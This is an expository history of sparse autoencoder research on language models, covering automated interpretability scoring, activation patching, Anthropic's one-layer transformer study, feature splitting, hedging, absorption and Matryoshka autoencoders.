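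Cunningham and colleagues replaced MMCS with a test of whether a short description of a latent could predict when that latent activates. They took the procedure from Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who had developed it earlier in 2023 to explain individual neurons.

1. Run Pythia on a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Record the latent's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
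2. Take the 20 fragments that activate the latent most. Give five of them to GPT-4, with the activations, and ask it to explain when the latent fires.
3. Give only the explanation to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the activation on each token of ten other fragments. Five of these strongly activate the latent, and five are random fragments in which its activation varies.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the latent's score, and a perfect prediction scores 1.

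A latent whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments gets no score, so the averages leave out the rarest latents.

An example from the July post shows how much the wording of an explanation can affect a latent's score. GPT-4 described one MLP latent as responding to "the dollar sign symbol", but it also responded to other currencies. In a list of prices in pounds, euros and dollars, its activations were 5.5 on "£", 3.7 on "€", 4.9 on "$" and zero on the other eleven tokens. Predicting activity on "$" alone gives a correlation of 0.55 with these values, while predicting equal activity on all three symbols gives 0.98. The latent's actual score across its ten fragments was 0.38. A low score can therefore come from a poor explanation or a poor prediction as well as from a latent with no clear meaning.

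A high score doesn't guarantee a single meaning either. The first five latents in the paper's layer 1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 explained the latent that scored 0.57 as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns. The latent that scored 0.55 had a much simpler explanation, words beginning with "w".

Mixing strongly activating and random fragments can also inflate the scores of individual dimensions. In the July post, the learned latents in the residual stream at layer 2 at first scored no higher than the individual dimensions. Some dimensions stay high throughout a fragment, for example one full of numbers. An explanation such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists" then lets GPT-3.5 tell these fragments from the random ones without predicting any of the variation within them.

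For example, if a dimension averages 8 in the five strong fragments and 0 in the five random ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each, then predicting the fragment's average for every token gives a correlation of 0.97 with the actual values. The July post reports separate scores for strong and random fragments, and the learned latents beat all the baselines on both.

The September paper still used the mixed score as its main measure. A random sample of ten fragments contains only 640 tokens, so it would probably include no strong activation of a rare latent. Every method scored much lower on random fragments alone, but the learned latents still beat the baselines, especially in early layers.

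### Results by layer

The main comparison used 150 directions per method in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, which has six layers, numbered 0 to 5. The autoencoders had 1,024 latents, twice the number of dimensions in the stream. The baselines were the stream's individual dimensions (its "neurons"), random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA).

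The learned latents scored far higher than the baselines in the early layers, but their lead shrank in later layers. In layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, the best baseline, and in layer 5 they scored barely higher than the baselines. Individual dimensions were no more interpretable than random directions, in contrast to the July post's result for layer 2.

Sparse autoencoders may work less well in later layers, but the scoring method could also explain the lower scores there. Later features may be more complex, and a latent's effect on the model's output may describe it better than the text that activates it, but GPT-4 received only the text. The team found a latent in layer 5, the last layer, that directly promotes closing parentheses, so at least some latents there have a clear role.

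Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether their comparison with PCA and ICA was fair. The bias of a learned latent is almost always negative, so the latent does not respond to weak activity along its direction, while a PCA direction responds to all activity. They therefore limited PCA and ICA to the same average number of active directions per input as a sparse autoencoder. Filtering out weak activity explained only a small part of the difference in scores. In 2024, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* also found latents much more interpretable than neurons, even after keeping only the most active neurons on each input.

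ICA's strong result is surprising because on synthetic activations it had matched planted features no better than chance. Either Pythia's activations suit ICA better, or a direction can be easy to explain without being one of the features that make up the data. The team suggested that ICA does well because it looks for directions whose activations are far from normally distributed. They reasoned that interference from many other features should add up to a roughly normal distribution, so a direction with unusually many large activations probably contains a feature. The evidence for this was modest, since the correlation between interpretability and the skewness of activations was only about 0.2 across the learned latents.

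Dictionary size made little difference to the scores. Even dictionaries with half as many latents as dimensions had similar averages, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The scores therefore don't indicate how many features a layer has, or show that it uses superposition at all. The automated score ignores features missing from the dictionary, whereas MMCS ignores surplus latents. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), by Heap, Lawson and colleagues, found that in many settings such scores were similar for trained networks and networks with random weights.

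### Changing a name in the model's activations

The automated scores depend only on when a latent activates. To test whether the model uses the latent's direction, Cunningham and colleagues used indirect object identification, a task in which a model completes sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" (the right answer is "Bob"). They made a target version of each sentence by changing the indirect object, for example from Bob to Vanessa, and tried to make the model treat the original sentence as if it were the target.

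The method, activation patching, replaces part of a model's internal activity during one run with activity from another. The team ran Pythia-410M on both sentences and encoded the residual stream at layer 11 of its 24 layers, counting from 0. At each token of the original sentence, they then changed a chosen set F of latents to their values from the target sentence:

x′ = x + Σⱼ∈F (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)fⱼ

Here x is the original activation vector, cⱼ and c̄ⱼ are the activations of latent j on the original and target sentences, and fⱼ is the latent's direction. The team then ran the rest of the model on x′ and compared its predictions with those for the target sentence using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

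The team counted a decomposition as more precise if it reduced the KL divergence to a given level with fewer patched directions or smaller changes to the activations. They used the ACDC search algorithm to choose the order for patching directions, running it separately for each decomposition and averaging the effect over 50 examples. The baselines were PCA and an autoencoder trained without the L1 penalty.

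Patching relatively few of the sparse autoencoders' latents was enough to shift the predictions towards the target. To reach the same KL divergence, the sparse dictionaries needed fewer patches and smaller edits than PCA. The autoencoder without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so sparsity seems to be the cause. The comparison did not include ICA, the strongest baseline in the scoring test.

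The number of patches differs partly because the methods represent inputs differently. Most latents are zero on both sentences, so patching them changes nothing, whereas nearly every principal component differs between the two. The smaller size of the edits is better evidence than the number of patches, because edit size doesn't depend on how many directions a method divides the change into.

PCA was better in one respect. Patching all its components turns the original vector into the target vector exactly. If every latent of an autoencoder is patched, the result is

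x′ = x̄̂ + (x − x̂)

where x̄̂ is the reconstruction of the target vector and x − x̂ is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct in the original. That leftover part still belongs to the wrong sentence, so the KL divergence does not reach zero. Larger L1 coefficients led to worse reconstruction and a higher minimum. The experiment therefore shows that a few latents carry much of the information about one name in one kind of sentence, but some of that information lies outside the dictionary.

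### A latent for apostrophes

Cunningham and colleagues also examined a few latents by hand. To see whether latent 556 had only one meaning, they counted which tokens activated it at each strength, instead of looking only at the strongest examples. It responded mainly to apostrophes, particularly at high activations, and the tokens that activated it weakly were mostly similar, such as other punctuation marks. The individual dimension of the residual stream that best represented apostrophes was much less specific. Apostrophes accounted for many of its strongest activations but very little of its weaker activity.

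The team then removed the latent's contribution from the residual stream and measured the change in the model's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token. The logit for "s" fell the most, which makes sense for a latent that detects the apostrophe in "let's" or a possessive. About 12,000 other logits also fell.

Latent 556 responded to only some apostrophes, while other latents responded to those in "I'll" and similar contractions, or in words like "don't". Pythia may represent these cases separately, or the autoencoder may have split one feature into several. The team found these latents by searching for those most active on a chosen apostrophe, so the example shows that such latents exist but not how common they are.

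### The generative assumption and the missing information

Cunningham and colleagues start from the sparse coding assumption. They call the unknown directions "ground truth network features" and aim for a dictionary that contains a close match for each one. They support the use of an L1 penalty by citing Conjecture's experiment and Wright and Ma's theory, both of which make the same assumption.

The team varied α and plotted the average number of active latents against the share of variance the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. If every input contained about five equally strong features, the error should fall quickly up to about five active latents and slowly after that. The curves had no such bend. The team took this as some evidence that the activations can reasonably be divided into sparse parts in more than one way, but said that confirming it would require many more experiments. A fixed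 set of features could also produce a smooth curve if their strengths varied widely, because each additional latent would then recover slightly less than the last.

The dictionaries also missed information that the model uses. When the team replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 40 corresponds to the uncertainty of a uniform guess among 40 tokens. The missing information could include rare features, the part of each activation that the L1 penalty removes, or structure that is not a sparse sum. The team proposed trying other autoencoder designs and training them to preserve the model's output instead of its activations.

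MLPs, the layers that Conjecture had studied, proved harder than the residual stream. Many latents were more interpretable than neurons, but many others never activated. Except in early layers, a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons might have fewer than half active enough to score, which left fewer usable directions than the layer had neurons. Many latents died even with α set to zero, so an overly strong sparsity penalty could not be the only cause. Cunningham and colleagues thought that latents got stuck more easily because the MLP's activation function leaves much of the space of possible activations unused.

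Using separate encoder and decoder matrices kept more latents alive, and the team planned to restart dead ones during training. But in September 2023 their method still could not reliably find more directions than there were neurons in the middle and later MLPs. Anthropic's parallel study, published in October 2023, focused on a single MLP layer.

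## Anthropic's one-layer transformer study, October 2023

Less than three weeks after the Pythia paper appeared, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported a more detailed study of a much smaller model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The team at Anthropic called this model "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". It was a transformer with one attention block followed by one MLP of 512 neurons, and it had a 128-dimensional residual stream. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile.

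A small model probably has fewer features, so a dictionary that takes little compute to train might cover most of them. With only one layer, the MLP's output also goes almost directly to the logits, so the team could calculate which next tokens each latent makes more or less likely. This calculation is much harder when other layers follow.

Anthropic's researchers trained autoencoders on just over 8 billion activation vectors without repeating any, more than 500 times as many as Conjecture had collected for a layer. More data made the latents seem sharper and easier to interpret. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, but most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096, or eight per neuron.

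### Changes to the autoencoder

The autoencoder resembled Conjecture's, with separate encoder and decoder matrices, but had an additional bias vector b₀:

c = ReLU(W(x − b₀) + b)

x̂ = Dc + b₀

The encoder subtracts b₀ from the input and the decoder adds it back, so the latents only need to describe how a vector differs from a typical one. This matters for MLP activations that have passed through a ReLU, because they are never negative and their average is far from zero. While working on toy problems, the team found that they needed b₀. Without it, when the artificial vectors had a constant offset, the autoencoder's loss curve no longer bent at the correct dictionary size.

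Bricken and colleagues also summed the L1 penalty instead of dividing it by the number of latents. They kept the encoder separate from the decoder because similar latents had encoder directions that tilted away from each other, which reduced false signals between them. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the study on another one-layer model and found that the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5.

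To revive dead latents, the team used a procedure called resampling. At four points in the first 100,000 of a million training steps, they looked for latents that had not activated in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 102 million vectors. They gave each one a new decoder direction copied from an input, which they chose with probability proportional to the square of its loss. They gave the latent's encoder the same direction at a fifth of the usual length, so that the latent would respond weakly at first and not disturb the others.

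Resampling worked better than leaving latents dead or giving them random weights, though it caused sudden jumps in the loss. In the 4,096-latent dictionary, 168 latents were still dead after training, and 292 more fired on fewer than one token in a million. The team regarded these rare latents as an artefact of training because almost none were interpretable. They suspected that the rare latents partly explained the two peaks Huben had found. The results below exclude both groups, about 11% of the dictionary.

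### The case against models without superposition

Bricken and colleagues had also tried to train language models without superposition, one of the three routes Elhage and colleagues proposed. They expected such models to perform worse but be easy to interpret. But even when they trained models with only one neuron active at a time, which rules out superposition, individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

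The explanation in *Towards Monosemanticity* uses a network with one neuron that is either on or off. The data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each determines a different next token. Language model training minimizes cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token.

If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and otherwise gives three tokens equal probability, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always gives two tokens equal probability, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, even though there is no superposition.

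The advantage grows with the number of features. With 100 equally common features and no neuron, the loss is ln 100, or 4.61. A neuron for one feature reduces it to 4.55, while a neuron for any 50 of them reduces it to 3.91. With squared error, the two kinds of neuron would perform equally well, each with an expected error of ½ in the four-feature example. Sparse autoencoders train on squared error, so the argument does not apply to their latents.

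The argument depends on there being fewer neurons than features. With one neuron for each of the four features, the loss would be zero and every neuron would be monosemantic. The argument therefore doesn't prove that monosemantic language models are impossible, but a model of practical size probably has far fewer neurons than useful features. The team concluded that changes to the architecture could not make language models fully monosemantic.

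### The choice of a weak method

The remaining approach was to extract features after training. In May 2023, Anthropic was focusing on this approach but still found sparse autoencoders more fragile than its alternating algorithm. By October, the team had chosen the autoencoder, partly because it can handle billions of vectors.

The Anthropic team also worried that stronger algorithms might find properties in the activations that the rest of the model could not access. Exact sparse coding requires a search over combinations of directions, which no transformer layer can carry out. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is one matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU, much like the first half of an MLP, so the model should also be able to access anything the encoder can detect. But the model may not use everything it can access, so the team had to test each latent's effect on the output separately.

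Anthropic's team also lacked a reliable way to tell whether training had succeeded. As in Conjecture's tests, a criterion that had worked on synthetic data failed on a language model. The information measure generally did not correspond to interpretability or sparsity on the transformer's activations, and some autoencoders with hundreds of active latents per token scored better than much sparser ones. The team instead judged the autoencoders by reading examples and measuring reconstruction error and how often each latent activated.

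### Human and automated ratings

Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement more than any metric. Adam Jermyn, a team member, rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. To avoid judging a latent only by its strongest examples, the team divided its range of activations into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons on a scale from 0 to 14. The scale covered his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text that activated the latent and the tokens the latent promoted.

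The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. Examples from the latents' lower activation intervals fit their interpretations less well, which could mean that the learned directions were slightly off. Because the only rater was on the team, the exact scores matter less than the size of the gap. Blinding may also have been imperfect, because latents activate much more rarely than neurons and their examples can look different.

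Latents also scored higher than neurons in automated scoring with Anthropic's Claude. Claude read an explanation of a latent or neuron and judged whether that latent or neuron would promote particular tokens. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

A control experiment revealed a problem with automated scores. The team shuffled the entries of each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed what the model had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. When Claude predicted activations from explanations, the median score was higher for this shuffled model than for the real one. Many of the shuffled model's latents responded to a single token, such as "file", which made them trivial to explain. Among the remaining latents, those from the real model scored higher, and Jermyn also rated the real model's latents higher. When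 Claude judged which tokens the shuffled model's latents promoted, it did no better than chance. Ratings that include a latent's effect on the output are therefore better evidence about what the model learned.

### A latent for Arabic script

The team examined several latents in detail, choosing ones whose meaning a program could check. One responds to Arabic script, which is easy to identify from its character codes. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate this latent. That share rises from 25% for the weakest activations to 98% for activations above 5.

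The latent does not respond to all Arabic text. It was inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where another latent was active. Across 40 million tokens, the first latent's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the program's score for Arabic script.

The latent's effect on the output fits the same interpretation. The tokens it promotes most are Arabic characters and fragments of them. When the team set the latent to zero in Arabic passages, the model predicted the Arabic tokens less well. The model would normally continue the numbers from 1 to 10 with more numbers, but it produced Arabic text when the team held the latent at its highest observed value. These effects are stronger evidence than the activating examples alone, because the autoencoder's training uses no information about how the activations affect the output.

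No single neuron matches the latent. The latent's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. A search of every neuron's 20 strongest examples found only one passage in Arabic, so a researcher studying only neurons would probably have missed the feature.

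The team also analysed latents for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64, which writes computer data as letters and digits. All were clear cases, so they show that the method can find such features but not how often it does.

### Agreement between two transformers

Conjecture had compared dictionaries trained on the same network, but Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same text from different random weights, then trained an autoencoder on its activations. Neuron 7 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 7 in the other, so the team couldn't compare the learned directions by cosine similarity. Instead, they ran both models on the same 41 million tokens and matched latents that activated on the same tokens.

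The Arabic latent had a counterpart in the second model with a correlation of 0.91. The median correlation between a latent and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, so most latents are not accidents of one training run. But a correlation of 0.72 leaves about half of the variation unshared, and both transformers learned from the same text, so some of the agreement may reflect patterns in that text.

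### How much of the layer the dictionary captures

To measure what the dictionary missed, the team replaced the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and compared the model's loss with two reference points:

share of loss recovered = (L₀ − Lᵣ) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the model's normal loss, L₀ is the loss with all MLP activations set to zero, and Lᵣ is the loss with the reconstructions. The share was 79% for the dictionary with 4,096 latents and 94.5% for the largest.

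These percentages probably overstate the quality of the results, because setting every activation to zero damages the model so badly that any reasonable replacement looks good. The team found that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP could reach similarly high percentages. Each additional percentage point may also require many more latents, because the missing features are likely to be rare. A recovery of 79% therefore does not mean researchers understand 79% of what the layer does.

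### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries added features that smaller ones had missed, and they also often replaced one general latent with several specific ones, which the team called feature splitting. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, the dictionary with 4,096 had three, and the dictionary with 16,384 had many more.

Two of the three base64 latents were easy to tell apart, since one responded mainly to letters and the other to digits. The distinction helps the model predict the next token. Two adjacent digits in base64 would normally form a single token, so after a token with one digit, the next token is unlikely to be another digit. The digit latent promoted much the same tokens as the letter latent, except for digits.

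The third latent responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text rather than other data, a distinction the team had not thought to look for. The latent puzzled them until they noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces.

Latents for common words also split. One of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred latents for "the", each for a different context. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical writing promoted words such as "denominator". In a larger one, a latent for "the" in machine learning text promoted "dataset" and "classifier". Latents could merge as well as split when the dictionary grew, so the pattern was more complicated than a tree.

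The autoencoder might be responsible for some of this. The L1 penalty is smaller when a single latent represents a common combination, such as "the in physics", than when separate latents represent "the" and "physics". But the team suspected that the model itself uses some of these combinations. The effects of separate "the" and "physics" features on the logits could only add together, and the model might predict better with a feature whose effect is specific to "the" in physics.

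Feature splitting changed the team's view of superposition. In the basic toy models, features spread out evenly because any overlap could cause errors. The directions learned from the transformer formed clusters instead, with the base64 latents in one group and the Arabic latents in another. Elhage and colleagues had already seen correlated features lie side by side, but Bricken and colleagues thought the clustering probably had more to do with features having similar effects on the output. Two features that promote nearly the same tokens need nearly the same effect on the neurons, so their directions can overlap without causing much error.

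Conjecture's synthetic activations had no such clusters, and once a dictionary had recovered all the planted features, there were none left for additional latents to represent. In the transformer, larger dictionaries kept yielding rarer and more specific features, even with 256 latents per neuron. Splitting may therefore help explain why Conjecture found no dead latents and no clear dictionary size in its language model, though undertraining could have produced the same result.

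Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise it at lower resolution. On this view, choosing the wrong dictionary size does less harm than it seemed to in 2022. They also considered whether some features form continuous families, in which case there might be no correct number of features.

### Interference weights

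The Arabic latents from the two transformers activated on nearly the same tokens, but their logit weights, the amounts by which they promote or suppress each possible next token, had a surprisingly low correlation of 0.23. In an extreme case, the activations of two latents for "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name *PLOS ONE* in citations, had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated. Both latents strongly promoted the full stop that follows "pone" but had different effects on the other tokens.

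Bricken and colleagues suspected that most of these weights were a side effect of superposition. The 4,096 latents share 512 neurons, and their effects pass through a residual stream with only 128 dimensions. A latent therefore cannot raise one token's score without slightly changing the scores of many others. Olah, Turner and Conerly returned to the toy superposition model to test this explanation in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025).

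They reinterpreted the model instead of changing its basic design. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), so each entry of the matrix U = WᵀW is a weight from one input feature to one output feature. The task is to copy every feature, so the ideal U has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, W = [1, −1] gives

U = [1, −1; −1, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The two entries of −1 are interference weights. Read literally, they mean that each feature suppresses the other, though nothing in the task calls for this. Setting them to zero would make every output exact, but a one-dimensional layer cannot do that without changing the useful weights too.

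The main experiment compressed 100 features, each active 2% of the time, into 20 dimensions. Olah and colleagues measured how much the loss changed when they removed each weight from U. Most weights were near zero and contributed little or nothing, but a smaller group of large weights was useful. The histogram looked much like the one for the Hebrew latent in 2023. When they trained a second model from different random weights, the useful weights were positive in both models but the interference weights were unrelated, as in the comparison of the two transformers.

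This simple model did not reproduce the base64 latent, whose useful weights overlap in size with the apparent interference. To get that overlap, Olah and colleagues used a task in which each output depends on several inputs, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Because of the overlap, researchers cannot remove interference just by ignoring small weights. Testing every weight separately is possible in a toy model, but the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features.

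The toy models show that superposition can produce the odd patterns, but not that it did so in the 2023 transformer. The researchers chose settings that matched those patterns and stopped training the simple model early because the match was closer at that point. They described the work as very preliminary and asked readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

### How much the synthetic results contributed

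Anthropic arrived at sparse autoencoders independently of Conjecture. It had already proposed dictionary learning and was training autoencoders on synthetic data when Conjecture published its result. Trenton Bricken, who first implemented the method at Anthropic and argued for it there, had come to it through his own research. His doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), includes earlier work in which he trained networks on images with an L1 penalty and weights of fixed length. The networks learned patterns like those in Olshausen and Field's studies of vision.

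Conjecture's contribution to Anthropic's choice of method is nevertheless well documented. Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey's team with focusing on dictionary learning, and sparse autoencoders in particular, when Anthropic was exploring them as one of several approaches. In May 2023, Anthropic cited the same team's autoencoder as the kind of method that would address its worries about stronger algorithms. Bricken's replication of the synthetic result shows that Anthropic took the result seriously, but it does not show that the company would have chosen another method without it.

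Synthetic data also helped at Anthropic, where Bricken and colleagues called toy models with known features "crucial" to their early progress. The bias b₀ came directly from such tests. The autoencoder and a way of debugging it carried over to language models, but the methods for choosing a dictionary size and the picture of evenly spread features did not.

The influence on Cunningham and colleagues was more direct, since their project grew out of a replication. In his later review of Conjecture's report, Sharkey estimated that it had saved research on superposition between 0.1 and 4 months. He also thought the two parallel studies partly justified publishing rough results quickly.

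Sharkey was judging his own work and gave no calculation for the estimate. The range is plausible for Anthropic, which had the idea, the people and working code before the report appeared. The report probably made a larger difference to the smaller team, which started from Conjecture's method and had no comparable programme.

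## What the synthetic data assumed about features

Before researchers applied sparse autoencoders to language models in 2023, the method had recovered known features only from synthetic data built on several simplifying assumptions. The table shows which experiments used each assumption. In the last column, which covers language models, "yes" means that the method relies on the assumption, since nobody designed those models' activations.

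| Assumption | Toy superposition models, September 2022 | Synthetic activations, December 2022, and their June 2023 replication | Language model studies, September and October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few features are active at once | Yes, in most runs | Yes | Yes |
| Features occur almost independently | Only in the basic runs | Yes | No |
| Features form no hierarchy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Each feature has one direction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
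| Directions are random | No, training chose them | Yes | No |
| There is no noise | Yes | Yes | No |

Later work has mostly tested what happens when features occur together, form hierarchies or need more than one direction.

### Features that occur together

In 2024, Demian Till argued that the L1 penalty could lead an autoencoder to invent features. *Feature Hedging*, by Chanin and colleagues, gives the example of an autoencoder that already has latents for red and for triangles and adds another for red triangles. Using one latent for a common combination incurs a smaller penalty than using two.

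Researchers tested this argument the same year. They trained a toy superposition model with two dimensions on two pairs of features, analogous to two colours and two shapes. Every input had one colour and one shape, each with a strength between 0 and 1. The model stored the colours as opposite directions along one axis and the shapes the same way along a perpendicular axis. When the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the model's hidden vectors, most of the learned directions were diagonals, each combining a colour with a shape. Changing the learning rate or the L1 coefficient did not reliably help, and neither did an extra penalty on latents with similar directions.

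Commenters replied that the autoencoder received only points in a plane, with no indication of which axes the experimenters considered the true ones. In one version of the data, the colour and shape in each input had equal strengths, so every point lay on a diagonal. A single diagonal latent could then describe each input exactly, which made the diagonals the sparser description. The researchers agreed that the features they had called true were not the natural ones for this dataset.

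The reply is less convincing for the other version, in which the two strengths varied independently and the points filled a square evenly. Independent component analysis could find the planted features' axes from the sides of the square, but the L1 penalty is still lower for latents along the diagonals. The activations sum to 1 on average when the latents lie along the axes, and to 2√2/3, or about 0.94, when they lie along the diagonals.

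The researchers also tried data in which 75% of inputs had only a colour or only a shape. If the toy model stores the features in the same way, the average sum is 0.63 for the axes and 0.77 for the diagonals, so the penalty is now lower for the planted features. More autoencoders found them, but not consistently. Training must sometimes have stopped at a poor solution, perhaps because such a small network gets stuck easily. Preliminary runs with larger dictionaries got stuck less often, which fits Conjecture's success with 512 features.

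### Feature hedging

Correlated features cause a different problem when the dictionary has fewer latents than there are features. Chanin and colleagues showed this with two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an autoencoder with one latent. Ideally, the latent would represent only one feature, and it did when the features were independent, but it often mixed in part of the other when they were correlated. The researchers called this feature hedging.

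| How often the second feature is active | What the latent learned |
|---|---|
| 20%, whether or not the first is active | The first feature only |
| 20% with the first, never without it | The first feature plus about a quarter as much of the second |
| 20% with the first, 10% without it | A mixture with a weak L1 penalty, the first feature only with a strong one |
| 10% with the first, 20% without it | The first feature minus some of the second |

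The cause is the squared error. Suppose the first feature is active alone on 30% of inputs and together with the second on 10%, always at strength 1. A latent that points exactly along the first feature misses the second one entirely, for an average squared error of 0.10. If the latent tilts by an angle θ towards the second feature and its activation is the projection of the input onto its direction, the average error is

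0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The error is lowest, at 0.07, when the latent is tilted by about 17 degrees. Tilting causes a small error on inputs with one feature but greatly reduces the error on inputs with both. An L1 penalty hardly changes this, because the latent is active on the same inputs whether or not it is tilted.

With one latent for each feature, the autoencoder learned both features correctly when they were correlated but not hierarchical. Conjecture's best results also came from dictionaries with at least as many latents as features, and its features were barely correlated, so its experiment could not have revealed hedging. In a language model, the dictionary is probably always too small, since Anthropic kept finding new features even in its largest dictionaries.

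To look for hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. They then added 64 latents to each autoencoder and continued training it, alongside a copy without the additions. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should move away from that feature. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would produce. The effect was strongest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still above zero with 65,536.

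In a separate test, they added a single latent, which came to respond to code that links style sheets to a web page. The old latent whose direction changed most responded to "rel", an attribute used mainly in such links. Hedging predicts this change when one feature is general and the other is more specific. The evidence is indirect, though, because nobody knows the true features of Gemma-2-2B, and interpreting the change in direction relies on the toy experiments.

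### Hierarchy and feature absorption

Adding latents reduces hedging, but it doesn't solve the problem of hierarchies. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for "animal" and "dog", and every input that activates "dog" also activates "animal", both at strength 1. An autoencoder with two latents could use one for each feature. It could instead use one for the combination of "dog" and "animal", and another for "animal" that stays inactive on dogs. If 5% of inputs contain a dog and 20% contain another animal, the L1 penalties are as follows.

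| Input | Cost with separate latents | Cost with a dog-plus-animal latent |
|---|---|---|
| Another animal | 1 | 1 |
| A dog | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2, or about 1.41 |
| Average over all inputs | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, but the one with the combined latent has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The encoder can keep the "animal" latent at zero on dogs by subtracting the strength of "dog" from the strength of "animal" (1 − 1 = 0). The latent's decoder direction still matches the "animal" feature exactly. Someone looking at the examples that activate the latent most would see various animals and might never notice that dogs were missing.

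In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used the term feature absorption for cases where a specific latent, such as one for "dog", absorbs the direction of a general one, such as "animal". Combining the two directions takes up no extra space in the limited dictionary, because "dog" never occurs without "animal" and so needs no second latent for "dog" alone.

The paper includes a proof that the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases. Let δ run from 0 for no absorption to 1 for complete absorption. The "animal" latent then has activation 1 − δ on a dog, and the other latent supplies the missing part. The proof allows the second latent's decoder direction to grow longer than 1, which exaggerates the saving, because the cost of a dog falls from 2 to 1. If the direction must have length 1, the cost is

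1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

which also falls steadily, but only to 1.41. The argument therefore still works under the usual rule about length.

Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents on synthetic data built from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one specific feature could occur only with a more general one, the latent for the general feature did not activate whenever the specific feature was present. The autoencoder still recovered the other two features.

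Absorption was weaker but still present when the data was less tidy. When the general feature's strength varied, its latent activated at 0.22 on an input where both features had strength 1, and did not activate when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75. Partial absorption also appeared when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

For a test on a language model, the researchers needed features they could label automatically, so they used the first letters of words. Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma models, has a latent for words that start with "S". This latent does not activate on the word "short", although the model can spell "short" and a linear probe (a classifier trained on labelled activations) can detect that it starts with "S".

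A different latent, for the word "short" in all its forms, activates instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for "S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent does on other words, so it contributes a similar amount of the "S" direction. Turning this latent off strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "S" part of its direction.

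They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, since it counts only cases in which the main latents do not activate at all and a single other latent takes their place. All of this evidence comes from spelling, so it does not show how common absorption is among other features. But a latent that unpredictably fails to activate would be unreliable for detecting deceptive behaviour, one of the uses the researchers had in mind.

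Conjecture's experiment could not have detected these gaps, because its data had no hierarchy and MMCS compares only directions. In the example of dogs and animals, the "animal" latent would get a perfect score.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows and hedging gets worse as it shrinks, so changing the size cannot solve both problems. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bussmann and colleagues proposed changing the training instead. A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after nested Russian dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size. The smallest might consist of the first 128 latents, the next of the first 512, and so on. Each must reconstruct the input using only its own latents, and the loss adds up all their errors.

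Suppose the smallest dictionary contains an "animal" latent but no latent for dogs. Its squared error on a dog is 2 if "animal" is inactive, because it then reconstructs nothing, and 1 if "animal" is active at strength 1. Minimizing the smallest dictionary's error therefore favors keeping the general latent active on dogs, and the larger dictionaries can add the details.

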